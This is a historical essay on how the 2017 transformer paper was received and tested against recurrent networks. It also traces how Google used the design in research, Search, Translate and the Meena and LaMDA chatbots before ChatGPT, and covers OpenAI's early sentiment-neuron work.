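The omissions in December are harder to explain this way, because by then the paper had been out for six months. *Highlights of 2017* (2017), by the applied machine learning research group Fast Forward Labs, left it out. The group's first research pick was capsule networks, a brain-inspired design that Geoffrey Hinton had published with two colleagues that autumn. Ruder did not name the transformer in his January newsletter either. The newsletter was mostly a list of links, so the omission means little by itself, but one of the new papers he recommended was about automatically designing better recurrent networks.

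For its late-December survey *The biggest AI stories of 2017*, Axios asked nine people to name the most important AI story of the year. Andrew Ng and Andrew Moore chose Libratus, a poker program that had beaten top professionals. Others chose medical AI, ethics, or the spread of machine learning hype to television advertising. Been Kim, who worked at Google Brain like several of the transformer's authors, chose the growing interest in explaining what AI models do.

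Only Hinton mentioned the transformer, and Axios added his answer after first publishing the piece. He listed three advances as the most impressive of 2017: the automatic design of neural networks, the chess program AlphaZero, and machine translation that used attention "to avoid the need for recurrence or convolutions".

This was high praise from one of the most respected people in the field. But Hinton also said that nothing in 2017 had been as spectacular as the arrival of neural machine translation in 2014 or AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in 2016. He therefore ranked the transformer below the recurrent translation systems it was about to replace. He also had a connection to the paper, since Aidan Gomez, one of its eight authors, had come to Google from Hinton's lab in Toronto.

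Britz gave the paper two sentences in his review of the year for WildML. He placed it within a wider move away from recurrent networks and repeated the claim of record results with a fraction of the training computation. He thought the year's biggest success was probably AlphaGo, and said that if he had to sum up 2017 in a sentence, he would call it the year of software frameworks.

Further down, Britz included "Attention Is All You Need" again in a short list of research projects that had stood out. Three places above it was OpenAI's "sentiment neuron", a network trained only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, which had learned to recognise whether a review was positive or negative. OpenAI would soon combine the two ideas by training transformers to predict text. Britz did not connect them, and there is no sign that others who reviewed the year did either.

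Citation counts would help show how quickly researchers took up the paper, but the earliest dated figure is from March 2019. By the 30th of that month the paper had 1,393 citations, according to *Transformer Networks for State of the Art Natural Language Processing*, a blog post by a robotics researcher at Berkeley. That averages about 65 a month from June 2017. The total includes citations from papers that came after BERT, the transformer-based language model that Google released in October 2018, so it doesn't show how many citations the paper received in its first six months.

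The researcher described the transformer as perhaps the most groundbreaking deep learning result of 2017, which was much stronger praise than Hinton or Britz had given it at the time. Yet the researcher had only just got round to learning how it worked, partly because a Berkeley course had set homework on it.

### Ignored, admired or seen as general?

People close to machine translation knew about the transformer within weeks and thought highly of it. People elsewhere in AI could easily miss it, and some who compiled lists of AI research professionally did miss it.

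The authors described the transformer as more general than their readers did, writing about images, audio and video from the start. Among the readers, the first reviewer came closest to this view with a prediction about the whole of NLP, and one person on Hacker News thought of chatbots. Others may have seen more without saying so publicly. DeepL would not describe its own model in public, and a company planning much larger transformers would have had little reason to announce them.

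In 2017, most of these readers admired the translation system because it scored higher and trained faster than the alternatives. Some expected the same design to improve other language software. None of these readers wrote that a much larger transformer, trained on ordinary text, might learn to do many tasks at once.

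## Independent experiments from 2017 to 2019

Vaswani and colleagues had not trained a recurrent network with the same techniques as the transformer, so readers in 2017 couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from self-attention. Several groups ran that comparison in 2018. The largest model in their experiments had about 380 million parameters, so the scores don't show what transformers can do today. The experiments were the best evidence available at the time, but they supported different conclusions.

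### Recurrent networks with the transformer's techniques

The most surprising result came from Google. *The Best of Both Worlds* (Chen, Firat and colleagues, 2018) rebuilt GNMT, Google's recurrent translation system, with techniques from the newer models. This was hardly an independent test, since the published version lists six of the eight transformer authors (all but Gomez and Polosukhin). But the team also included people who had built GNMT, so it had a stake in both designs.

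Chen and colleagues called the new network RNMT+. It used multi-head attention, label smoothing and layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a layer to keep training stable. All six encoder layers, instead of only the bottom one, read the sentence in both directions. They trained the rival designs in the same software on the same data, but took GNMT's scores from the 2016 paper.

| System | French BLEU | German BLEU | Sentences per second per GPU | Parameters (millions) |
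|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 38.95 | 24.67 | not given | not given |
| ConvS2S | 39.49 | 25.01 | 80 | 263 |
| Transformer, base | 39.43 | 27.26 | 160 | 93 |
| Transformer, big | 40.73 | 27.94 | 50 | 375 |
| RNMT+ | 41.00 | 28.49 | 30 | 379 |

Less than a year after the transformer paper, Chen and colleagues reported a recurrent network that beat the transformer on both of the paper's test sets, by small margins of 0.3 and 0.5 BLEU. Their published error ranges measure how much the score fluctuated late in training, so they don't show whether a second run would have ranked the two models the same way.

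RNMT+ also needed more hardware. On French, both models trained for about five days, but RNMT+ used 32 GPUs and the big transformer used 16, so RNMT+ took twice the GPU time. On German it took about 1.7 times as much. RNMT+ needed slightly less arithmetic per sentence, though, with 28 billion operations for one pass through the network against the transformer's 31 billion. Multiplying these figures by the speeds in the table suggests that the transformer did nearly twice as much arithmetic per second on each GPU. The paper's argument about parallel computation therefore held up well, even though the transformer no longer led in quality.

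Chen and colleagues then removed one technique at a time, using the French data. Without multiple attention heads, the transformer lost 0.9 BLEU and RNMT+ lost 0.6. Without label smoothing, the transformer lost 0.2 and RNMT+ lost 0.7. Without layer normalisation, neither model would train. These techniques had arrived with new architectures, but a recurrent network such as RNMT+ could use them too.

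In *How Much Attention Do You Need?*, Domhan (2018), who worked at Amazon, took the opposite approach to the same problem, starting with a plain recurrent translator and adding the transformer's parts one by one, except self-attention. The scores below are for English to German, averaged over three runs, and each row keeps the changes above it.

| Model | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Plain recurrent network | 23.8 |
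| Several attention heads | 24.4 |
| Position markers | 24.1 |
| Layer normalisation | 24.0 |
| Attention to the source in every decoder layer | 25.5 |
| Transformer-style feed-forward networks | 26.7 |
| Transformer | 27.6 |

The recurrent network closed 2.9 points of the 3.8-point gap without any self-attention, mostly through the last two additions. That figure understates the importance of self-attention because the network started from a weak baseline. A more standard recurrent translator scored 25.5 in the same experiments, and the network with the borrowed parts beat it by only 1.2 points. Self-attention accounted for the remaining 0.9 points, and for 0.7 on Latvian to English.

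Chen's recurrent network beat the transformer and Domhan's didn't, perhaps because Chen and colleagues had designed theirs to outperform it. Domhan used much narrower networks and kept everything except the recurrence as close to the transformer as possible. Domhan's tables also contain no training times, so they don't show the transformer's speed in training, the advantage that was easiest to demonstrate.

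Both studies also mixed the two designs and found that the transformer's design mattered more in the encoder than in the decoder. Chen and colleagues scored 41.12 BLEU on French with a transformer encoder and a recurrent decoder, but only 39.92 with the reverse. They concluded that the transformer was better at encoding the source and the recurrent network better at generating the translation. Domhan found that replacing self-attention with a recurrent or convolutional layer lowered the German score by at most 0.2 BLEU in the decoder, but by up to a full point in the encoder.

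In hindsight, this is the most misleading result of the period. OpenAI built GPT from the decoder, the half of the Transformer that a reader of these two papers in 2018 would have chosen to replace. Translation is easier for a decoder than language modeling because it produces one sentence at a time and can draw on the source. Neither study tested how well a decoder could continue a long text without a source.

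### Grammar and meaning

Other researchers directly tested what networks had learned about language, because BLEU scores don't measure this. One common test uses sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". To choose "are", a network has to connect the verb to "keys" rather than the nearer noun, "cabinet". Self-attention connects any two words in one step, so it ought to do well on this test.

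*The Importance of Being Recurrent for Modeling Hierarchical Structure* (Tran, Bisazza and Monz, 2018) compared small LSTMs with small transformers on subject-verb agreement in English. The models were trained either to predict the next word or to predict whether the verb should be singular or plural. The LSTMs did better on both tasks, and their lead grew with the distance between subject and verb and with the number of distracting nouns.

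Tran and colleagues also tested the two designs on an artificial language of logical formulas, where the task was to identify how two formulas were related. The designs performed about equally when trained on formulas of every length. The LSTM did better when the training formulas had at most six logical operators and the test formulas had up to twelve. They concluded that recurrence "should not be sacrificed for efficiency" where hierarchical structure matters, though they accepted that transformers did at least as well at translation.

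This was also a language modelling comparison, which the transformer paper lacked. The LSTM reached a perplexity of 67.1, and the transformer did slightly worse, at 69.1. The models had two to four layers and were trained on a tenth of an already modest data set, so the result was poor evidence about larger models. Still, in March 2018 it counted slightly against transformers as predictors of ordinary text.

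That August, Tang, Müller and colleagues ran a larger test with full translation systems in *Why Self-Attention?* (2018). They gave each system a correct translation and one or more copies with an error, and checked whether it assigned the correct one a higher probability. In the English-to-German set, the error was a verb that didn't agree with its subject. In the other set, from German into English or French, it was a mistranslated ambiguous word, such as "snake" for "Schlange" when it meant a queue.

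After publication, they repeated both tests with Domhan's settings, which gave all three designs the same supporting parts. The table shows the percentage of correct choices. The agreement figures cover only verbs more than ten words from their subject, and the word meaning figures are for German-to-English translation.

| Network | Agreement | Agreement, shared parts | Word meaning | Word meaning, shared parts |
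|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 95.1 | 96.9 | 84.0 | 88.1 |
| Convolutional | 84.9 | 85.0 | 82.3 | 87.2 |
| Transformer | 97.1 | 96.6 | 90.3 | 89.1 |

These results count against the transformer paper's path-length argument, its only theoretical reason to expect better quality. The convolutional network, like the transformer, had shorter paths than the recurrent network, yet it did far worse at agreement. The transformer and the recurrent network were about equal. A NIPS reviewer had asked for separate scores on long sentences to test the same argument, and these results were a reasonable substitute.

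The transformer's clear advantage was in word meaning, but this advantage shrank from 6.3 points to 1.0 when the recurrent network had the same supporting parts.

Tang and colleagues also found a likely reason for Tran's result. Tran and colleagues had used transformers with only two or four attention heads. In a similar small setup, Tang's transformer got 71.9% of the long-distance verbs right with two heads and 75.3% with eight, while BLEU barely changed. The recurrent network still did better, at 77.7%, so the number of heads explained only part of the difference.

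In late 2018, a sceptic could reasonably suspect that the transformer would lose its lead. Researchers had recently seen carefully tuned LSTMs overtake newer language models, and ConvS2S had lost its translation record within about a month. RNMT+, a recurrent network, had already got slightly ahead of the transformer, but it had needed up to twice the GPU time, which weakened the sceptic's case.

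### Hard to train

Researchers who wanted to test the transformer independently first had to train it successfully. For *Training Tips for the Transformer Model*, Popel and Bojar (2018) used about four years of GPU time at Charles University in Prague to work out how to train it to translate from English to Czech, using Google's released code.

They found that small changes in settings could ruin a training run. The learning rate has to start near zero and rise gradually, which is called warm-up. With the default 16,000 steps of warm-up the big model trained well, but with 12,000 it failed. The model was also sensitive to batch size, the amount of text that each GPU processes before the network updates its weights. A batch of 1,450 word pieces worked, but with 1,400 the translations suddenly got much worse after two hours and recovered only slowly.

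The number of GPUs mattered more than one would expect. Eight GPUs took 40 hours to reach 25.6 BLEU, and two took 203 hours. A single GPU had not clearly passed that score after 25 days. A student with one graphics card could easily have concluded that the transformer was overrated. The first NIPS reviewer had already had trouble reproducing it.

With the right settings, though, Popel and Bojar's model outscored the University of Edinburgh's system, which had won the 2017 WMT translation contest. After eight days of training on eight GPUs, their model reached 23.8 BLEU on the contest's test set, against Edinburgh's 22.8. Edinburgh had combined several recurrent models and added machine-translated training data, while Popel and Bojar used a single model without such data. They had no human ratings of their model's output, and they knew that BLEU could rank systems wrongly.

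Even so, they wrote that it was "very difficult to predict" which architecture would win in the long term, since that also depended on things like stability, model size and the availability of good code.

### Adoption

The code problem was already easing. *The Annotated Transformer* (Rush, 2018) reprinted most of the paper with about 400 lines of working code between the paragraphs. Rush, a researcher at Harvard, wrote that people generally considered the transformer "quite difficult to implement correctly", and noted that the warm-up schedule was very important. A related version of the code scored 26.9 BLEU on German, close to the 27.3 the paper reported for its base model.

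Rush also described the transformer as a new architecture for many other language tasks. In a workshop version that July, Rush said one purpose was to encourage researchers to consider it for new results. This view was broader than most readers had expressed in 2017, though Rush's examples were still translations.

The best figures on adoption come from the 2018 WMT contest, whose results appeared that autumn. In *Findings of the 2018 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT18)*, Bojar, Federmann and colleagues (2018) counted 29 systems built on the transformer, about three quarters of those they classified. Four used the older design of an encoder and decoder with basic attention, three translated phrase by phrase, and two relied on hand-written rules. The transformer's share a year earlier was probably zero, because the paper and its code came out shortly after the 2017 contest.

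Facebook, Microsoft, Alibaba and Tencent all entered transformers, as did many universities. Edinburgh combined transformers with recurrent networks for Estonian and Finnish, but used only recurrent networks for its other languages. Stahlberg, de Gispert and Byrne (2018), in *The University of Cambridge's Machine Translation Systems for WMT18*, combined recurrent, convolutional and transformer models with a phrase-based system, and reported "small but consistent gains" over strong groups of transformers alone.

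This widespread adoption doesn't conflict with the controlled comparisons. A team with a deadline needs a system that trains quickly and scores well, even if a recurrent network might catch up with twice the GPU time, and by 2018 several free toolkits included a transformer. Adoption on this scale is strong evidence that the transformer was the best practical choice for translation. It is weaker evidence that self-attention was the reason, and it provides little evidence about other uses.

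In March 2018, Hassan, Aue and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that their system matched professional translators on news stories from the 2017 contest. Researchers later debated how to test such claims, in work such as *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020). The abstract of Microsoft's paper attributes the result to its "latest neural machine translation system" and doesn't mention the transformer, so people who read only the headline result had no reason to connect it with the 2017 paper.

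### What small comparisons could not reveal

Almost all of these studies compared the designs at one or two sizes. None was meant to measure how the transformer's advantage changed as models and data grew, which readers needed to know to see that the transformer would matter far beyond translation.

In some of the experiments, the transformer seems to have gained more from extra data than recurrent networks did, though this is easier to see now than it was then. When Tang and colleagues trained on about 135,000 sentence pairs, the recurrent network scored 7.3 BLEU and the transformer 7.2. With 5.9 million pairs, the scores were 23.3 and 26.7. Domhan's best recurrent network trailed the transformer by 0.3 BLEU with 200,000 pairs and by 0.9 with 5.9 million. However, a BLEU point doesn't mean the same thing at 7 as at 25, and Domhan used different test sets and network widths for the two data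 sizes.

Popel and Bojar's results on model size were mixed. Their big model beat the base model by up to 1.8 BLEU after three days, and on the full 58 million sentence pairs it was still improving after a week on eight GPUs. But a model one and a half times the size of the big one did no better, and they left it out of their main results. This could be read as a limit to the gains from size, though it may have come from the settings, the training time or the task, since a better model has little room to improve on translations that are already nearly right.

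Chen and colleagues ended with open questions, including how well each architecture's learned representations would transfer to other tasks. OpenAI made a first comparison of that kind two months later by testing its first GPT against an LSTM. Measuring how the gap changed with scale required training both designs on ordinary text at many sizes, and researchers did not publish such comparisons until 2020.

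## What Google did with the transformer before ChatGPT

Google used the transformer in its research and its search engine before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It also built chatbots early, but mostly did not release them to the public. The common claim that Google invented the transformer and then left it unused until ChatGPT is therefore wrong about research and search, though closer to the truth about chatbots.

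### One model for eight tasks

*One Model To Learn Them All* (Kaiser, Gomez and colleagues, 2017) appeared on 16 June 2017, four days after the transformer paper. It presented MultiModel, a single network trained on eight tasks at once. The network recognised speech, labelled photographs, captioned pictures, parsed sentences, and translated English to and from German and French. Seven of the eight transformer authors wrote the paper, all except Polosukhin.

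MultiModel consisted mostly of convolutions, with some attention and mixture-of-experts layers, though people sometimes count it as a transformer. It scored 21.2 BLEU on English-to-German translation, where the transformer had just scored 28.4, and its five best guesses about a photograph included the right label 86% of the time, against 95% for the best system. Kaiser and colleagues had spent little time tuning it and expected the gap to shrink.

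The more interesting result was that the network did better at parsing, a task with little data, when it also trained on other tasks. It got 11.7% of the trees completely right when trained only on parsing, 12.7% with photographs added, and 14.5% with all the other tasks added. It is odd that photographs would help with grammar, and Kaiser and colleagues guessed that the two tasks share some basic computations. They gave no error ranges, so the one-point gain from photographs may be due to chance.

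Most of the transformer team was already trying to build a general model the week the paper came out. In *MultiModel*, a post on Google's blog, Kaiser and Gomez (2017) asked whether language, vision and sound might converge on one design. But they relied on collecting more labelled data sets, so each new ability still needed its own examples.

The code for MultiModel was part of Tensor2Tensor, the library that Kaiser announced on 19 June together with the transformer's code. The library let researchers replace the body of a model and keep the data handling and training settings, which the first NIPS reviewer had found hard to get right. Google's researchers used it for years. The Wikipedia-writing model, BERT and the chatbot Meena, all described below, used its code or built on its version of the transformer.

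### A model that wrote Wikipedia articles

In January 2018, Liu, Saleh and colleagues, including Kaiser and Shazeer, trained transformers to write the opening section of a Wikipedia article from its title and source documents (*Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences*, 2018). The training set had 1.87 million articles. The sources for each article were the pages it cited and Google search results. Together they often ran to tens of thousands of words, so a simple word-matching step first picked out the most relevant paragraphs.

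Liu and colleagues then removed the encoder. They joined the source text and the article into one long sequence, with a marker between them, and trained the decoder to predict every word from the words before it:

p(w_1, …, w_N) = Π_j p(w_j | w_1, …, w_{j−1})

This is ordinary language modelling. To generate an article, they gave the model the source text and had it continue. Dropping the encoder removed almost half the parameters, and they suspected it also kept the network from learning the same things about English twice. Today's chatbots also produce their answers by continuing a text.

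The scores below are ROUGE-L, which measures, from 0 to 100, how much the output overlaps with the real article. Source length is in word pieces.

| Model | Source length | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 500 | 12.7 |
| Full transformer | 500 | 34.2 |
| Decoder only | 4,000 | 33.6 |
| Decoder only, compressed attention | 11,000 | 36.2 |
| Decoder only, compressed attention, 256 experts | 7,500 | 38.8 |

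The LSTM scored very poorly, but the comparison was unfair because it had only two layers and its vectors had length 128, a quarter of the transformer's. Comparing the transformers with each other is more informative. The full transformer could not learn from 2,000 word pieces of source text, while the decoder could process 4,000 before the GPU ran out of memory. With the longer source, the decoder predicted the text better but had a slightly lower ROUGE score. The clear gains came from compressed attention, which merges neighbouring keys and values to keep the table of attention scores small.

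The models also learned to write people's names in other scripts, such as an English name in Hindi, though nobody had set out to teach them this. Liu and colleagues found that these transliterations were often correct even when the real article did not contain them.

They also trained a version that wrote whole articles from only a title. When given "Wings Over Kansas", the name of an aviation website, the model instead wrote fluent articles about an album, a 1965 show co-hosted by Mel Brooks and a 2010 film.

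Google therefore had a transformer that could write long, fluent and completely invented text five months before OpenAI published its first GPT. Liu and colleagues treated it as a summarisation system. They thought the most valuable next steps were choosing better source paragraphs and handling longer inputs, and they didn't suggest training the same design on general text.

### BERT

Google's best-known language model of 2018, *BERT*, used only the transformer's encoder. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (October 2018) pretrained it on 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, using two tasks that needed no human labels.

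In the main exercise, Devlin and colleagues hid some of the words and trained the network to predict them. For "The keys to the cabinet ___ on the table", the network can use the words on both sides of the gap, whereas a model that reads from left to right can use only the words before it. They selected 15% of the word pieces, then blanked out 80% of these, swapped 10% for random words and left 10% alone, because real text has no blanks and the network shouldn't come to depend on them. In the second exercise, the network predicted whether one passage followed another in the original text.

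Once BERT was pretrained, adapting it to a particular task took one extra layer and a short round of training on labelled examples. With the pretrained model, anyone could reproduce every result in the paper in an hour or less on a single TPU rented from Google.

The main test was GLUE, a collection of language understanding tasks. One task, which has only 2,500 training examples, is to decide whether one sentence follows logically from another. ELMo, in the first row, is an earlier pretrained model that used LSTMs.

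| Model | GLUE average | Small logic task |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM with ELMo | 71.0 | 56.8 |
| OpenAI's first GPT | 75.1 | 56.0 |
| BERT, 110 million parameters | 79.6 | 66.4 |
| BERT, 340 million parameters | 82.1 | 70.1 |

These averages leave out one faulty data set. On the official leaderboard, the larger BERT scored 80.5 and GPT scored 72.8. BERT also set records on all eleven tasks that Devlin and colleagues tried.

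Google's researchers made the smaller BERT the same size as GPT to compare the two. The designs were almost identical apart from the direction of reading, but GPT had trained only on books, so some of BERT's 4.5-point lead may come from also training on Wikipedia. The gain from the larger BERT is easier to interpret. In translation, making the transformer bigger had added little once scores were high. After pretraining, tripling the size helped even on a task with 2,500 examples, where one would normally expect a large network to do badly.

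Sixteen months after the original paper, Devlin and colleagues left out a full description of the transformer because its use had "become common". They also argued that reading only from left to right was "sub-optimal" for judging whole sentences and could be "very harmful" for tasks such as question answering. They were right on the tests of 2018. Researchers at Google now had a good published reason to prefer BERT to GPT, but BERT was trained to fill in missing words, which made it awkward for writing text.

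### Larger models

Google kept building transformers, and they soon became very large. The table lists the largest version of each system. Tokens are words or pieces of words.

| System | Date | Parameters | Training data | Use before ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiModel | June 2017 | not given | eight labelled data sets | research |
| Wikipedia writer | January 2018 | not given | 1.87 million articles with sources | research |
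| BERT | October 2018 | 340 million | 3.3 billion words | research, then Search |
| T5 | October 2019 | 11 billion | 750 gigabytes of web text | research |
| Meena | January 2020 | 2.6 billion | 40 billion words of online conversation | internal chatbot |
| GShard | June 2020 | 600 billion | about 13 billion sentence pairs | translation research |
| Switch Transformer | January 2021 | 1.6 trillion | the web text used for T5 | research |
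| LaMDA | May 2021 | 137 billion | 1.56 trillion words of dialogue and web text | internal chatbot, small public trial |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 540 billion | 780 billion tokens | research |

T5 kept both halves of the original transformer and treated every task as producing output text from input text. To translate a sentence, the user put "translate English to German" in front of it. The model classified a sentence by writing out the name of the category. T5 scored 88.9 on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, compared with 89.8 for people. Google released the trained models three years before ChatGPT, so outsiders could download a Google transformer that wrote text, although it was a tool for researchers and they couldn't chat with it in a browser.

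The parameter counts for GShard and the Switch Transformer are a bit misleading, because both used Shazeer's mixture-of-experts idea, which leaves most of the parameters unused at any moment. PaLM used all 540 billion of its parameters for every token, and had three times as many as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. It could explain jokes and work through multi-step arithmetic problems after seeing a few examples. Google published a paper about PaLM seven months before ChatGPT came out, but didn't open the model to the public.

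### Open code and a patent

Google made the transformer's design public, which was normal at the time. Google's own translation system depended on attention, which Bahdanau and colleagues had published from a university, and Facebook had released ConvS2S a month before the transformer paper. Kaiser said the research community already expected open code because it helps others replicate results, and he invited outsiders to contribute to the Tensor2Tensor library. Google also had a commercial interest in sharing the library, since it ran on TensorFlow, Google's software for neural networks.

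Hiring was another reason for Google to publish its research. The 2023 news article *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* reports that many scientists joined Google on the promise that they could keep taking part in the wider discussion in their field. It also describes how Google tightened its rules on publishing after ChatGPT. DeepL showed that secrecy was possible in 2017, but Google would have lost some of the people who came up with the transformer if it had chosen secrecy.

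Google patented the design. Patent Leaderboard's *Ashish Teku Vaswani* lists the first US patent, dated 22 October 2019. A second, *Attention-based sequence transduction neural networks* (Gomez, Jones and colleagues, 2020), belongs to Google and lists all eight authors as inventors. The company also filed in Canada in May 2018, less than a year after the paper, and Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues (2023) received that patent more than five years later. A separate application, *Attention-based decoder-only sequence transduction neural networks* (Goodrich, Kaiser and colleagues, 2020), lists the seven people behind the Wikipedia-writing model.

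A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, so in principle Google could have tried to charge for transformers. There is little sign that the patents slowed anyone down. Several of Google's competitors had entered transformers in the 2018 translation contest, a year before the first US grant. Google had also released its code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets users of that code use the contributor's patents on it. Large technology companies often collect patents mainly to protect themselves against lawsuits, and Google probably obtained these for the same reason.

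The patent filings show that Google thought the design was worth owning, though a company that size patents many things that never prove useful. When Google announced its chatbot LaMDA in May 2021, it still described the transformer as something it had "invented and open-sourced in 2017".

### Search

On 25 October 2019, Google announced that it was adding BERT to its search engine, starting with English-language searches in the United States (Abril, 2019, *Google Says Its Latest Tech Tweak Provides Better Search Results. Here's How*, Fortune). In its blog post *Understanding searches better than ever before*, Google said it expected BERT to help with one in ten of those searches. It also used BERT in two dozen countries to improve featured snippets, the short answers that appear above the normal results.

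One of its examples was the query "2019 brazil traveler to usa need a visa". The older system gave too little weight to the word "to" and returned pages for Americans going to Brazil. BERT could recognize that the query was about a Brazilian travelling to the United States.

One in ten is a large share for a service that handled billions of searches a day. Google called the change its biggest step forward in five years, but supported this with hand-picked examples and gave no measure of how much the results had improved. Its spending is more convincing, since some BERT models were too demanding for the usual hardware and Google used TPUs to serve search results for the first time. By October 2020, it reported that BERT was involved in almost every query in English.

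Google put a new kind of network into Search 28 months after the transformer paper and 12 months after BERT, which is fairly quick for a product that most of the company's income depends on.

### Translate

The transformer was a translation model, so Google Translate was a natural first product for it, but sources disagree about when Translate adopted it. A 2024 history of the paper in Wired says Google began using transformers in its products in 2018, starting with Translate. Google's own account suggests a later date.

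On 8 June 2020, Caswell and Liang wrote on Google's research blog that the company had replaced GNMT, its recurrent system from 2016, with a hybrid (*Recent Advances in Google Translate*). They credited recent improvements to techniques introduced "over the last year" and measured them against the GNMT models. Google therefore most likely made the general switch between mid-2019 and June 2020.

Google may have used a transformer for a few languages before that, but Caswell and Liang do not mention it. Wired's date could also come from the research behind the hybrid, since Chen and colleagues had tested this combination in April 2018. Without an announcement from 2018, the later date is safer.

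The hybrid had a transformer encoder and a recurrent decoder, the pairing that had done best in the 2018 tests. The recurrent decoder was also much faster in use, which matters for a free service with a huge number of users. A transformer decoder has to process information from all the previous words each time it adds a new one, while a recurrent decoder only updates its hidden state.

The new models scored 5 BLEU points higher on average across more than 100 languages, and 7 points higher on the 50 languages with the least data. Human raters confirmed the gains. Google had also cleaned up its training data, added machine-made sentence pairs and trained one giant model on many languages together, so the transformer encoder accounts for only part of the improvement.

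The delay was partly a sensible engineering decision. Google knew the transformer well. In its main translation product, it used the encoder, the half that helped most, and left out the decoder, which would have slowed the service down. The decoder was the part that OpenAI was scaling up in its GPT models.

### Meena

In January 2020, *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong et al., 2020) presented Meena, a chatbot designed to talk about any topic. Meena used a variant of the transformer found by an automated search, with one encoder block and 13 decoder blocks. Training took 30 days on 2,048 TPU cores. Meena had 1.7 times as many parameters as GPT-2, OpenAI's model from the year before, and was trained on 8.5 times as much text.

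Crowd workers scored Meena by chatting with it and judging whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. Specificity matters because a bot that answers "I don't know" to everything makes sense most of the time. The final score is the average of the percentage of replies that made sense and the percentage that were specific. Meena got 79% and people got 86%. Mitsuku, a bot that had won the Loebner Prize for humanlike conversation five times, got 56%, though the team tested a different version from the one that competed.

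Adiwardana and colleagues also found that versions of Meena that were better at predicting text, as measured by lower perplexity, tended to score higher. Perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in the score. They concluded that humanlike conversation was "potentially within reach" if they could lower perplexity further, though they weren't sure the trend would continue. They published these results nearly three years before ChatGPT was released.

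Google didn't let the public try its chatbot Meena. Adiwardana and Luong (2020) wrote in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, a post on the company's blog, that safety and bias were still a challenge and that Google might release the trained model to researchers in the coming months. Jack Clark, who then worked at OpenAI, noted the different release strategy in his newsletter Import AI (2020) and wondered whether scaling up this kind of model could ever lead to human-grade conversation.

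The *Wall Street Journal* published a fuller account in March 2023, which Fox Business also ran as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. Gaurav Nemade, a former Google product manager and a co-author of the Meena paper, said the team had wanted at least a limited release of Meena, similar to OpenAI's release of GPT-2. He said Google's leaders refused because Meena did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness. A Google spokesman said Meena had been through many reviews and that the company had barred wider releases for various reasons.

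### LaMDA

Shazeer joined the project, which the team renamed LaMDA. Google announced it in May 2021 with two prerecorded conversations in which LaMDA played the planet Pluto and a paper aeroplane. 9to5Google reported that no product used LaMDA yet, although Google planned to bring it to Search, Assistant and its office software. In the announcement, Google warned that language models can absorb bias, copy hateful speech and repeat misleading information.

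In January 2022, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues published the detailed evidence for these worries in *LaMDA*. They tested models with 2, 8 and 137 billion parameters and found that larger ones conversed better but were hardly any safer. They plausibly attributed the small safety gain to pretraining, which rewards a model for predicting text that contains both safe and unsafe remarks.

LaMDA improved a great deal with extra training on conversations that crowd workers had rated, and with the ability to look things up. In one chat, its first draft included the false claim that the Australian sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired the painter Joan Miró, though Miró's career was almost over before her first solo exhibition. After a search, LaMDA replaced the claim with a true one about Japanese flower arranging. Even with these aids, known sources supported only 73.2% of its replies about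 the outside world. Thoppilan and colleagues wrote that LaMDA was still far from human performance on safety and factual support.

These results make it hard to dismiss Google's public reasons as an excuse. People rely on Google for facts, but a quarter of its chatbot's factual statements were unsupported, and Google's researchers had found that making the model bigger would not be enough to fix this.

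The same *Wall Street Journal* article, as carried by Fox Business, also describes less noble reasons. Current and former employees told the paper that executives feared damage to the company's reputation and search advertising. The executives had seen Microsoft withdraw its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users goaded it into praising Hitler. The subject became more sensitive when the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru left in 2020 after a dispute over a paper about the risks of such models. Google Assistant had over 500 million monthly users, and from 2020 its team experimented with using LaMDA to answer questions, but executives did not offer a public demo.

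In August 2022, Google eventually began letting limited groups of people in the United States try LaMDA in an app called AI Test Kitchen, which restricted them to a few set activities. It announced its own chatbot, Bard, within about ten weeks of ChatGPT's release, explaining that there was now so much excitement that it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. Factual errors in Bard's first preview confirmed that the accuracy problem remained. The safety concerns were probably sincere, but how much weight Google gave them depended on what competitors were doing.

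Google's caution also makes sense because if a chatbot makes something up, the falsehood comes from Google, whereas if BERT misunderstands a query, the user gets a less useful list of other people's web pages. When ChatGPT arrived, Google had been using transformers to interpret searches for three years, but had let only small groups of outsiders talk to one of its chatbots. Even in Translate, which has to write text, Google still used a recurrent network to write the output when it introduced the hybrid.

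## What OpenAI did with it, and how the two records compare

OpenAI was founded in San Francisco in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. It published its first transformer language model in June 2018, a year after the transformer paper. It then trained larger and larger versions of the same kind of model, a decoder that predicts the next piece of text. Google had the design first and far more computers, so the difference between the two records needs explaining.

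### The sentiment neuron

OpenAI had a use for something like the transformer before the paper came out. Alec Radford, a researcher there, wanted neural networks that could hold a conversation. According to *What Does OpenAI Really Want?*, Steven Levy's 2023 Wired profile of the company, Radford first trained a language model on 2 billion Reddit comments, and it failed. OpenAI had little computing power, so he switched to a narrower kind of text, Amazon product reviews.

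This worked much better, as OpenAI reported in *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* on 6 April 2017. Radford and his colleagues trained an LSTM with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million reviews, which took a month on four GPUs. They then fed the values of those units into a simple classifier that judged whether a sentence was positive or negative. The classifier got 91.8% right on a standard test, against 90.2% for the best earlier system. With only 232 labelled examples, it matched a leading system trained on 6,920.

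A single unit seemed to hold nearly all the information about sentiment, and the researchers could make the network write a positive or negative review by overwriting that unit's value. *Interpretability and feature representations*, a later analysis, found that a classifier did almost as well without this unit, and that 100 randomly chosen units did better than this unit alone. That weakens the claim about a single neuron, but not the more important result that the network learned about sentiment when its only task was to predict characters.

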